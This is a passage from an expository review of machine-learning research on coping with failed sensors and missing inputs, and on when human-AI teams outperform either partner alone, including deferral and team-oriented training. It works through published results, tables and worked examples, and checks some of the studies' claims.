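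An unprepared network can fail badly when it loses an input. Many self-driving cars, for example, combine cameras with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested three object detectors that use both. Without LiDAR, the detectors' scores fell to 0.0 out of 100, even though the cameras still worked. Losing the cameras did less harm. The detectors had come to depend on LiDAR, as the pump alarm depends on vibration.

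Zhang and colleagues added a pathway that works from camera images alone and trained it first. They then trained the whole system with both sensors in half of the examples, only the cameras in a quarter and only LiDAR in a quarter. This raised the score without LiDAR to as much as 34.7. Accuracy with both sensors also rose, by up to 1.4 points. The extra pathway and the additional training may explain part of that gain, so it does not prove that removing sensors during training does no harm to accuracy.

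*MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector trained with a milder form of removal, at a rate of 15%. It keeps 85.2% of its usual score without cameras and 67.3% without LiDAR.

A broken sensor may also send false data instead of none. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that adding a corrupted sensor can make a system perform worse than it would with one good sensor alone. It proposes a network that estimates how reliable each source is and gives less weight to unreliable camera data. Under sensor failure, this network lost 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, compared with about 5 for a strong competing system. The two were about equally accurate in ideal conditions.

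### Missing data types and the cost of preparation

The same weakness affects models that combine text with images. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on both with models trained on text alone, in 27 combinations of model and data set. The models trained on both did best in all 27 when they had both text and images, but did worse than the text-only models in 26 when the image was missing. Removing the image lowered their F1 score, which is out of 100 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, by 4.74 points on average and 20.29 at worst.

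These results support Terziyan and Kaikova's choice to train a separate channel for each loss. A model that has always had images learns to process text together with them, which leaves it worse at text alone than a model that never had images. Sui and colleagues also found that the drop in text-only performance was larger when the layers combining text and image differed more from the same layers in a text-only model (a correlation of 0.91).

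They tested two remedies on a task in which the model judges whether a sentence fits a picture. One was to train the model both with and without images from the start. The other was to edit a single layer of a trained model to make it more like the same layer in a text-only model. The table shows the change in F1 compared with ordinary training.

| Model | Trained both ways, image missing | Trained both ways, image present | One layer edited, image missing | One layer edited, image present |
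|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention (links parts of the text to parts of the image) | +13.57 | −0.94 | +8.06 | −0.11 |
| CLIP with mean pooling (processes text and image separately, then averages) | +2.16 | −1.40 | +1.43 | −0.97 |
| BLIP-2 (a vision-language model) | +4.41 | −0.53 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Sui and colleagues recommend the edit, which lowers accuracy less when the image is present. But training both ways helped more in all three models when the image was missing, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points when the image was present. It seems the better choice for a system that can expect to lose an input fairly often. With the cross-attention model, it gives higher average accuracy if the image is missing in more than about 6.5% of cases. With CLIP, the threshold is about 39%.

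Medical data are often incomplete from the start. *MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine sets of medical and wearable-sensor data, removing 20% or 50% of the channels or cutting gaps in them. The models had been trained on data with the same kind of loss. Accuracy here is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over all the tests, the accuracy of Maestro, a model that also dropped up to 40% of its inputs during training, fell from 0.856 to 0.825. The accuracy of another model, ShaSpec, fell less, from 0.799 to 0.787, but Maestro was still more accurate after the loss, which matters more to a patient.

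An alternative is to fill in the missing data. In heart recordings with 12 channels, Zheng and colleagues found that filling in data helped when a channel had gaps but lowered accuracy by 0.006 to 0.028 when whole channels were missing. Their program reconstructed each channel only from that channel's own data, so it had nothing to work from when the whole channel was missing. A program that also used the other channels might do better.

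*No Modality Left Behind* (2025) avoids the growing number of channels by using a system that generates a model to suit whichever types of medical data are available. When only a quarter of the training cases were complete, the system reached a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) of 0.46, compared with 0.44 for both random removal and filling in, and 0.38 for standard training. Most of the improvement therefore came from preparing for missing data by any of these methods, and the more elaborate method added little. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) similarly found that, on one set of hospital data, specialised methods for missing inputs did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

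### Robots that lose the use of a leg

A failed motor is a lost output for a robot. Because robots learn by trial and reward, they can also learn substitute actions, which a network cannot learn from the labelled examples in the multichannel design. For example, a robot with a dead leg can discover which movements still carry it forward.

In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues published a method of this kind, Intelligent Trial and Error. The robot uses a library of behaviours computed in advance to guide a small number of tests after the damage, according to *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026). Nobody has to prepare a separate plan for each injury, but the robot needs time to experiment, and every attempt changes its position and speed, which affects the next one. Kim's method allows for this by choosing short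 tests that the robot can run one after another without anyone resetting it, and it improved the final gait in all three classes of damage tested.

*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the multichannel design. The network controlling its four-legged robot has a separate set of layers, called an expert, for each kind of failure. A second network detects failed motors from recent measurements of the robot's movement and selects the matching expert. Adding experts takes more memory but hardly any more computation, because only one runs at a time.

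In simulation, Turrisi and colleagues compared this system with a single network of similar size in four conditions: no failure, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg and two failed hind legs. The two performed about equally well without a failure, but the experts' advantage grew as the damage became more severe. Separate experts can also learn from different rewards. A robot with two failed hind legs has to drag its body, so the researchers dropped the reward for keeping the body at a normal height.

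A single network can also handle motor faults without separate experts. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a 68 kg robot to walk after its motors lost power, without a fixed strategy for each faulty leg. The network estimates the robot's condition from its joint and motion sensors and adjusts how quickly the robot steps. It worked in simulation on uneven ground and with the real robot on flat ground.

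### Mapping the empty regions of the data

A dead sensor can also produce a combination of readings that never occurred in training. If vibration, heat and noise always rose together in the pump's records, a reading of high heat and noise with no vibration falls in an empty region of the data. A system with a map of such regions could flag the reading as unfamiliar without a separate fault detector for each sensor.

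Terziyan and Nikulin (2021), in *Semantics of Voids within Data*, worked out several ways to draw this map. The simplest uses two data points from different classes. If the points are at (2, 2) and (6, 4), the circle whose diameter is the line between them has its centre at (4, 3) and a radius of about 2.2. If the circle contains no other data, it is a void, and the correct class is most doubtful at its centre. A new case there might belong to either class, or to one that is not in the training data.

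Their program uses the map to choose training examples. It starts by treating the whole area as one void. It then finds the centre of the largest void, adds the nearest real example to its selection and redraws the map. It repeats these steps until the remaining voids are small or contain no unused examples.

They tested the selection on eight public data sets with a classifier that gives each new case the class of its nearest stored example. The better version of the program kept 19% of the examples on average. The error rate averaged 23.6% with the selected examples and 25.4% with the full data. The article gives the first average as 24.84%, but that doesn't match its eight individual results. The selection did better than the full data on five data sets and worse on three.

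This is evidence that the voids carry useful information, but not that they can reveal a broken sensor, because Terziyan and Nikulin did not test whether their map catches unfamiliar cases. They also reduced every data set to two dimensions, where voids are easy to find. With many sensors, searching for them takes a lot of computation, and almost every new reading lies far from the stored ones. The map would miss some failures in any case, because a dead vibration sensor sends the same 0 as a working one when the pump is healthy.

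### When a person has to take over

That last case is dangerous if someone relies on the alarm, because the alarm is silent both when it is broken and when the pump is healthy. A failure can also go unnoticed when a network is well prepared for it. If a car still detects most objects without LiDAR, its driver may have no reason to pay closer attention until the car misses one.

In the multichannel design, people can also use the signal that selects the backup channel to see which sensor has failed, and so which of the system's judgements to check. A single network trained with random removal produces no such signal unless engineers add one. Zhang and colleagues' system calculates how much to use its camera-only pathway, but they caution that this number is not a calibrated estimate of whether LiDAR is reliable.

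Turrisi and colleagues' fault detector estimates the probability of each type of failure. Engineers could use these probabilities to trigger a warning as well as to choose an expert, though deciding when to hand a case to a person is a separate problem with its own methods. The detector needs a series of measurements, because a single one does not always reveal a failed motor. Any warning would therefore come after the failure, and the person would then need more time to react.

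## When a person and a model together beat either alone

Handing a case to a person helps only if the person is more likely than the model to get it right. Dividing the cases well can make the person and the model together more accurate than either alone. Researchers call this complementarity.

Outperforming both the person and the model is harder than outperforming the person alone. According to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, many studies have found that people did better with AI advice, but mainly because the AI was more accurate than they were. In that case a person can improve by accepting all of the AI's advice, which leaves little reason to involve the person, apart from ethical and legal ones.

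### Error overlap and the ceiling

How much a pair can gain depends on its error overlap, the share of cases that the person and the model both get wrong. In every other case, at least one of them has the right answer. The pair's ceiling is the accuracy it would reach if it always used that answer, which is 100% minus the error overlap.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, write the overlap as:

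P(both wrong) = eH·eM + ρ·√(eH(1−eH)·eM(1−eM))

Here eH is the share of cases that the person gets wrong, and eM is the model's share. Their product is the share that both would be expected to get wrong if their errors were unrelated. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is positive if they tend to fail on the same cases and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. Multiplying ρ by the square root converts it into a share of cases. The formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged, so it holds for any person and any model.

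In a made-up set of 100 cases, the person and the model are both right in 75, only the model is right in 10, only the person is right in 5, and both are wrong in 10. The model alone scores 85 and the person alone 80. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of cases, and the ceiling would be 97. The actual overlap of 10% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.49 and lowers the ceiling to 90.

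Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that no way of choosing between two answers can beat the ceiling. Blending the answers can sometimes beat it. For example, if a parcel weighs 10 kg and the person guesses 8 kg and the model 14 kg, their average is 11 kg, which is closer than either guess. But "fracture" and "no fracture" can't be averaged, so the ceiling matters most when the answers are categories.

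### How different the errors are

People and image classifiers fail on rather different cases. For *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues collected nearly 29,000 judgements from 145 people on 4,800 images distorted by noise, each showing one of 16 things, such as a bear or an oven. Five neural networks labelled the same images. Some images fooled at least four of the networks but none of the six people who judged them, while others fooled at least five of the six people but at most one network.

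A statistical program then combined the answers and confidence of two labellers at a time. It estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These correlations are between underlying scores for each label, so they aren't the same quantity as ρ, but they also show that a person's and a network's judgements are less alike than two people's.

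In their theory, pairing two equally accurate labellers multiplies the strength of one labeller's evidence by √(2/(1 + r)), where r is the correlation between their scores. The factor is 1.20 for a correlation of 0.4 and 1.08 for 0.7, so a second opinion helps more if it comes from the other kind of labeller, whose scores are less correlated with the first's. Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" differently, to mean that a person and a network together beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Mixed pairs did this only when the person and the network were about equally accurate.

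The factor stays above 1 for any correlation below 1. Guo and colleagues, however, argue that above a certain correlation no rule based on answers and confidence can produce a gain. Their threshold is an approximation for partners who do little better than chance, but they apply it to partners who are right 80% of the time and conclude that such partners can gain only if the correlation is below 0.8.

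The derivation does not support this. For two partners with the same accuracy a, the formula for the threshold reduces to a²/(1 − a). This gives 0.5 at chance but 3.2 at 80% accuracy, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. The formula for the best possible accuracy is also wrong in a simple case. If two partners are each 80% accurate, their errors are unrelated and their confidence scores carry no information, the formula gives a joint accuracy of 90%, but they could do no better than 80%.

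The overlap formula implies no such cut-off. With ρ at 0.8, two partners who are each 80% accurate still disagree in 6.4% of cases, and choosing the right answer in all of those would raise their accuracy to 83.2%. Guo and colleagues' data fit a more modest claim, that gains shrink as the partners' errors coincide more often. Pairs below their threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, and pairs above it gained 0.3.

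The correlation between the person's errors and the model's matters even more when the person doesn't know how accurate the model is. Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that such a person can still be sure of an average gain if the model's forecasts contain a minimum amount of information and the errors are negatively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the model is informative enough, and the person's own judgement noisy enough, to outweigh the errors they share.

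They measured this correlation for GPT-5, a language model from 2025. It was 0.22 for forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.96 for questions about future events from the ForecastBench collection. The second figure is hard to interpret because people and the model both had a higher mean squared error on those questions (0.51 and 0.45) than they would have had by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question (0.25).

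### Choosing between the two answers

A high ceiling helps only if something picks the right answer when the two disagree. A router is the rule or model that decides whose answer to use, and a person who reads a model's advice before deciding does the same job. If q is the share of disagreements in which the router picks correctly, the pair in the example scores 75 + 15q.

Tossing a coin gives a q of 0.5 and a score of 82.5, which is worse than the model alone. Always following the model gives a q of 10/15, or two thirds, and a score of 85. The pair therefore beats the model only if q is above two thirds. In general, q has to exceed the share of disagreements in which the more accurate partner is right.

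*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collects counts from seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw a model's answer and then made a final decision. The values of q from these counts are 0.49, 0.52, 0.55, 0.56, 0.58, 0.69 and 0.86. The two highest values come from the two studies that used a real AI system. The other five studies used simulated advice.

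The doctors also changed some answers on which they and the model had agreed, and q does not include these changes. In the study of spinal X-rays, the changes corrected 10 of the 14 judgements that both had got wrong, but introduced errors in 16 of the 177 that both had got right.

To combine two partners well, a router needs information about how their answers relate to each other, such as a record of who was right in which kind of case. Information about how reliable each partner is isn't enough. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows this for calibrated partners, who are right in, for example, 70% of the cases to which they give a 70% chance. Any rule for combining such partners that is guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate one must essentially always follow the same partner, except where the other is completely certain.

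Such a record can improve the choice. On the noisiest images, the program that Steyvers and colleagues built was right 63.6% of the time when it used only the two answers. With the same people and networks, it was right 74.8% of the time when it also used both partners' confidence and the labels that each tended to mix up.

### When a gain is possible at all

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out what the final decision-maker has to get right. They divide cases into kinds and assume that, within each kind, the combined error lies somewhere between the person's error and the algorithm's. If the algorithm has the lower error on average, the pair beats both partners when:

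Σ pᵢ·wᵢ·(hᵢ − aᵢ) < 0

For each kind of case i, pᵢ is its share of all cases, hᵢ is the person's average error, aᵢ is the algorithm's, and wᵢ is the weight the final decision gives the person, from 0 to 1. The sum is how much the person's involvement adds to the algorithm's average error, so it has to be negative for the two together to beat the algorithm alone.

In the example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. There are two kinds of patient, equally common. In every row of the table, the doctors alone are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5.

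| Doctors' error for each kind | Algorithm's error | Weight on the doctors | Average error together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the top row, the decision relies on the doctors where they are worse, and the result is worse than either partner alone. In the middle row, it relies on them where they are better, but their advantage with the second kind of patient is too small to offset the error they add with the first. The pair beats the algorithm only in the bottom row, where the partners' strengths differ more.

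The formula also shows when a gain is impossible. If the algorithm is at least as good as the person for every kind of case, no term in the sum can be negative. If the weight is the same for every kind of case, the sum is that weight times the difference between the average errors, which can't be negative either. A person who always averages their own answer with the algorithm's will therefore never beat it under these assumptions.

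Complementarity can also make results worse for some of the people affected. Donahue and colleagues prove that for at least one kind of case, the combined system can do no better than the person alone. In the bottom row, the average error for the second kind of patient rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the kinds correspond to groups such as men and women, one group's error may rise while the other's falls.

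People can also give an AI's advice the wrong weight because they count the same information twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who neglect the overlap between the AI's information and their own. In the model, when the overlap is moderate, a person and an AI together beat either alone only if the AI's ability falls within a middle range. With a weaker AI, people lose more by misusing the advice than they gain from its information, and a stronger AI does better alone. The range narrows as the overlap grows.

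### A less accurate model that helps more

Suppose engineers redesign the model in the 100-case example. The new model fails in 8 cases that the original and the person both get right, but succeeds in 4 that they both get wrong. The table compares the new model with the original and with a third model that fails in the same 8 additional cases but has no new successes.

| | Original | Redesigned | Ability removed, nothing gained |
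|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | 67 | 67 |
| Only the model right | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Only the person right | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Model's own accuracy | 85 | 81 | 77 |
| Ceiling | 90 | 94 | 90 |
| Score of the pair | 75 + 15q | 67 + 27q | 67 + 23q |

The redesign lowers the model's own accuracy from 85 to 81 and raises the pair's ceiling from 90 to 94. It also creates 12 more disagreements, in which the pair can pick the wrong answer. If q is the share of disagreements the pair resolves correctly, the pair gains 12q correct answers but loses 8 from cases that the person and the model both used to get right. The redesign therefore helps only if q is above two thirds, and q was lower than that in five of the seven clinical studies.

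A model that gives up L shared successes to fix G shared failures improves the team's results if q is above L/(L + G). If the engineers had given up only 2 cases to gain 4, a q of just over one third would have been enough.

Byun and Wilder report a small real example of such a trade. They tried 12 times to make GPT-5's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. Only one attempt, which asked the model for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments, turned the correlation negative. The model's own mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined forecast fell slightly, from 0.00510 to 0.00490. People's forecasts alone, after a statistical correction, had an error of 0.00524.

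### Four ways a limit can help

Removing an ability can't raise the ceiling by itself, because a model that loses some right answers and gains none can't increase the number of cases in which at least one partner is right. The last column of the table shows the mildest outcome, in which the person still gets all 8 lost cases right. The ceiling stays at 90, but the pair scores 8(1 − q) points less than before, because the router now has to pick the person's answer in those 8 cases, where either answer used to be right. If the model had lost cases that only it got right, the ceiling would have fallen too.

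A deliberate limit therefore has to change something else. It can free capacity for cases that people miss, as in the redesign. A small network has a limited number of weights, and a training method that rewards it for being right where people are wrong could make better use of them. A limit does not automatically have this effect. When Byun and Wilder restricted the context that GPT-5 could use for the ForecastBench questions, the correlation between its errors and people's stayed at about 0.97.

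A limit can also make the model's errors easier to predict, which raises q. If the engineers know which 8 cases the redesigned model gave up, they can send all of them to the person. The pair then loses nothing on those cases, and it gains if it gets any of the 4 new ones right. A planned weakness has an advantage over an accidental one because the engineers know where it is. However, the router has to recognise the cases in advance, which it can do if the limit is "no X-rays of children" but not if it is "no X-rays that turn out to be difficult".

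Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how much it helps to know when a model is wrong. They showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which colour was most common. Each person then saw the answer and confidence score of one of five AI assistants, and could change their mind. The researchers had set each assistant's accuracy and its AUC, the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

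| Assistant's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The assistant with 55% accuracy helped people more than three assistants with 66%. Its score had an AUC of 0.99, so it separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. A person could accept the answers the score marks as right and use their own judgement for the rest. This would give about 55 + 0.57 × 45 = 81% if their 57% accuracy held on those remaining cases. The same strategy would give about 84% with the more accurate assistant, so people came closer to the best possible result with the weaker one.

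The lower accuracy itself did not help, however. Li and Steyvers set accuracy and confidence separately, and the two assistants with an AUC of 0.99 led to the same result. A limit would therefore have this benefit only if it produced the sharper confidence scores. Participants also saw the right answer after every trial, which made it much easier to learn how reliable a score was than it usually is at work. In Li and Steyvers's theory, a less accurate model can't be the better adviser for someone who is only guessing, because that person should always accept the advice.

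Limiting a model may also change how people behave. The 100-case example treats the person's accuracy as fixed, but someone who works with a model that is nearly always right may stop checking it. If they accept every answer from the original model, the pair scores 85 and the person's 5 extra successes are lost. A weaker model might keep the person attentive, but the improvement would have to be large, since the model in the last column beats 85 only if q is above 18/23, or about 0.78. It would take experiments to find out whether people respond to weaker assistants this way.

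Finally, limiting a model can remove a danger, which may justify some loss of accuracy. Suppose that an ability leads to serious harm in one case in 100,000, and that each such harm is as bad as 10,000 ordinary errors. On average, that equals 10 ordinary errors per 100 cases, so removing the ability is worthwhile if it lowers accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. However, it can be very hard to estimate how likely and how bad a rare harm is.

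### Why complementarity is a poor measure on its own

Measuring accuracy alone would miss that benefit. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity should not be the sole standard for judging people and AI systems that work together. Researchers can establish it only once they know the right answers, so it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to trust the model about the next patient. It also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time, training and effort it takes. An average gain can hide a loss for some group of patients, as the example from Donahue and colleagues shows.

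The test also measures only relative performance. A person and a model that both perform poorly can pass it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, and no pair can pass it if the model is already perfect.

The measure is especially misleading for deliberately limited models, because weakening a model lowers the score that the pair has to beat. Suppose q is 0.6 in the 100-case example. The original model scores 85 alone and 84 with the person, so the pair fails the test. After the engineers remove 8 of the model's right answers and add none, the pair scores only 80.8, but it passes because the better partner is now the person, who scores 80. Anyone testing a limited model should therefore also compare the pair with the unrestricted model, both alone and with the same person.

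Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one of several signs that a way of working is reliable. They would also check whether it stays accurate after the model is updated or the cases change, how errors are spread across groups, and whether the gain depends on more monitoring than people can keep up.

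## Training a model for the cases people get wrong

Ordinary training counts every error the same, whether or not a person would have caught it. It therefore doesn't favor a model like the redesigned one in the 100-case example, which gave up cases that a person already gets right. To produce such a model, engineers have to change what training rewards.

### Training the model and the router together

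Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained a model and its router as one system. For each case, the router decides whether to pay a cost c for a person's answer. Training aims for the highest average of:

q(x)·[u(y, m(x, h)) − c] + (1 − q(x))·u(y, m(x))

Here x is the case, y the right answer and h the person's answer. The router's decision q(x) is 1 if the router asks the person and 0 otherwise. The model's answer is m, which can take h into account if the router has asked the person, and u is the value of that answer (for example, 1 if right and 0 if wrong). Ordinary training improves only u(y, m(x)), the value of the model's answer when it doesn't have the person's answer.

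Training works by small adjustments, which a yes-or-no decision doesn't allow, so Wilder and colleagues let q take any value between 0 and 1 during training. The simpler of their two methods minimises:

ℓ(y, q(x)·h + (1 − q(x))·m(x)) + c·q(x)

The function ℓ is a standard measure of error, applied to a blend of the person's answer and the model's.

A made-up example shows how this weakens the model where people are strong. Let the error ℓ be the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Suppose more training on a case would raise the model's own probability for that answer from 0.2 to 0.8. If q is 0.9 and the person is right, the blended probability rises from 0.92 to 0.98, and the error falls by 0.06. If q is 0.1 and the person is wrong, the blended probability rises from 0.18 to 0.72, and the error falls by 1.39. Learning the case the person gets wrong reduces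 the error about 22 times as much, so a model that can't learn both will learn that one.

The other method estimates how much asking the person would help. It predicts the right answer from the case alone, the answer the person is likely to give, and the right answer from the case and the person's answer together. If the expected improvement is worth more than c, the router asks the person. Wilder and colleagues compared joint training with training each part separately.

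They tested both methods on two tasks, using answers that people had given earlier. The first task was to sort images from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies, into five classes, with 10,000 images for training and 4,000 for testing. The person's answer came from a single volunteer, and the correct answer was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers. The second task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using 127 images of tissue slides. The person's answers came from pathologists under realistic time pressure, and the correct answers came from an expert with unlimited time.

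The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss, which is the classification error plus a penalty for asking. The figures are for the method that estimates the value of asking, over a range of penalties. A negative figure means joint training did worse.

| Task | Model | Smallest reduction | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 21.8% | 38.9% | 73.3% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 hidden neurons | 2.1% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
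| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 hidden neurons | −1.1% | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| Cancer slides | One layer | −3.1% | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Cancer slides | Two layers, 20 hidden neurons | 0.3% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Cancer slides | Two layers, 50 hidden neurons | 0.0% | 0.03% | 2.3% |

The smallest models gained most from joint training. A small model can't fit every case, so some errors are inevitable, and joint training shifts them to cases where a person can catch them. A larger model can fit more cases, so it has fewer errors to shift. Gains also grew when Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, because it then mattered more which errors the model made.

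The pattern didn't hold for the simpler method on galaxies, where joint training reduced the loss by 29% for two-layer models and by only 10 to 15% for one-layer models. Limited capacity is a reason to train a model for teamwork, but it isn't a benefit in itself. The percentages compare models of the same size, so they don't show that a small model trained for teamwork beats a large one trained in the ordinary way.

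The cancer slides are the clearest example of the trade-off. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group that made up only 10% of the slides. The separately trained model was wrong on 29% of that group and the jointly trained model on none of it, but the jointly trained model made more errors on slides that the pathologists nearly always got right. The group contained only about 13 of the 127 slides, so the improvement was roughly four slides. The total loss fell by about 2%, and not all the differences on this task were statistically significant.

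### How the selection of cases affects people

Using stored answers assumes that people would do equally well on whatever cases the router sent them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption, also with galaxies, in *Too Much of the Same*. They first showed that routers tend to send people a lopsided selection. In a set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed the condition in question. Three standard methods each deferred about 10% of all cases, but between 38% and 48% of the cases with that condition.

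They then asked 226 people to each sort 150 deferred galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% non-smooth galaxies. People classified 75% of the images correctly in the balanced set, but only about 65% in each unbalanced set. They did worse on whichever class was more common. For smooth galaxies, accuracy was 79% when 10% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when 90% were.

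The images came from the same pools in every group, so the difference came from the mix. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even split and began to doubt their own judgement after a long run of identical answers. In the lopsided groups, a switch to the other answer was more likely to be wrong after a longer run. That analysis was exploratory, and participants received no feedback and no warning about the mix. A warning might remove much of the effect. Without one, a router trained on stored answers could overestimate the accuracy of the people it relies on.

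### A separate output for deferral

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, built the router into the model. Besides the usual outputs for the classes, their model has one for deferral, and the system passes the case to the expert when that output has the highest score. For each example, training minimises:

L = −(1 − r + αr)·log p(right class) − r·log p(defer)

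Here r is 1 if the expert got the example right and 0 otherwise, and the p's are the probabilities the model gives to its outputs. If the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, and the model has to learn the right class. If the expert was right, the second term also rewards deferral. The engineer chooses α, which sets how much the model still has to learn about examples the expert gets right.

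Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with α at 1, the ideal solution defers to the expert exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. The proof puts no limit on the model's complexity. A limited model may do better with a lower α, because training then gives less weight to the cases the expert gets right.

They showed this with artificial data containing two groups. The expert could classify one group well, and the model could draw only straight boundaries. Over 200 trials with α at 0, the system was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than a method that trained the classifier separately and then compared its confidence with the expert's. With α at 0.5 or 1, the advantage disappeared because training still pushed the model to fit both groups. This is good evidence that a simple model can help more by leaving part of a task to the expert, though the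 experiment was designed to make that possible.

The formula also implies that a low α can make the system defer to a less accurate expert. Suppose that, for some kind of case, the model could be right 95% of the time and the expert 60%, with unrelated errors. With α at 1, the scores for the model's best answer and for deferral are in the ratio 0.95 to 0.60, so the model answers. With α at 0, only the 40% of cases that the expert gets wrong count towards the model's answer, so the ratio becomes 0.38 to 0.60 and the system defers. Engineers therefore have to tune α on separate data.

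Most of the experts in Mozannar and Sontag's experiments were simulated. In one of the more realistic tests, they used about fifty people's labels for each of 10,000 small photographs to imitate an average annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time. The system answered 52% of the images itself and reached 96.3% accuracy overall, while the older method of comparing confidence reached 95.1%. Joint training also helped when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew half the classes, it scored 70.1% and the older method 62.3%.

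Combining two decision-makers can also make a system less fair than either one alone. In a test on offensive tweets, a classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 23 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was 3 points for the simulated expert, but it grew to 45 when the older method combined the two. Mozannar and Sontag's method did not significantly reduce this gap.

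*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that this family of losses lacks a guarantee for restricted types of model. Training may fail to find a simple classifier and router that together make no errors, even when such a pair exists. This matters most for small models, which have the most to gain from giving up part of a task.

The other limit applies to any system that picks one of two answers. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) considers a task in which the model sees one feature and the expert sees another. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally likely, and each combination is its own class. The model and the expert each have to guess the feature they can't see, so each is right half the time. At least one of them is right in 75% of cases, so no router can do better than that. If the expert told the model the missing feature instead of giving a finished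 answer, the model would always be right.

### Is the most accurate model the best teammate?

In deferral, the system decides who answers. Often the person decides instead, after seeing the model's advice. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a person who either accepts the model's answer or solves the case without it. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −β, and solving the case costs λ in effort. A rational person who is right with probability a should accept when the model's confidence is at least:

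a − λ/(1 + β)

In the main tests, the person was always right, λ was 0.5 and β was 1, so the threshold was 0.75. When the model's confidence is below that threshold, its accuracy doesn't matter, because the person will ignore its advice. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained models for the team's expected utility, which rewards them for being right when their confidence is above the threshold, even if they become less accurate below it.

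The table shows results for their linear models on four real data sets. Expected utility credits the model with the probability it gave to the right answer, while actual utility counts only whether the final decisions were right.

| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary and team training | Expected utility, ordinary and team training | Actual utility, ordinary and team training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 72.9%, 48.2% | 0.487, 0.500 | 0.575, 0.500 |
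| German loans | 75.4%, 73.9% | 0.529, 0.529 | 0.594, 0.575 |
| Deaths in hospital | 88.1%, 87.7% | 0.694, 0.760 | 0.800, 0.765 |
| Reoffending | 66.9%, 49.9% | 0.485, 0.500 | 0.520, 0.500 |

Actual utility fell on all four real data sets, which doesn't support Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that the most accurate model is not necessarily the best teammate. One reason for the drop is that expected utility rewards extra confidence even when no decision changes. If the model raises its probability for a right answer from 0.80 to 0.99, and the person accepts the answer either way, expected utility rises from 0.60 to 0.98 while actual utility stays at 1.

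The 0.500 in two of the rows is exactly what the person gets by solving every case alone. On the credit data, the new model had learned to be uncertain about every case, so it contributed nothing. The ordinary model, measured by actual utility, had improved on the person working alone.

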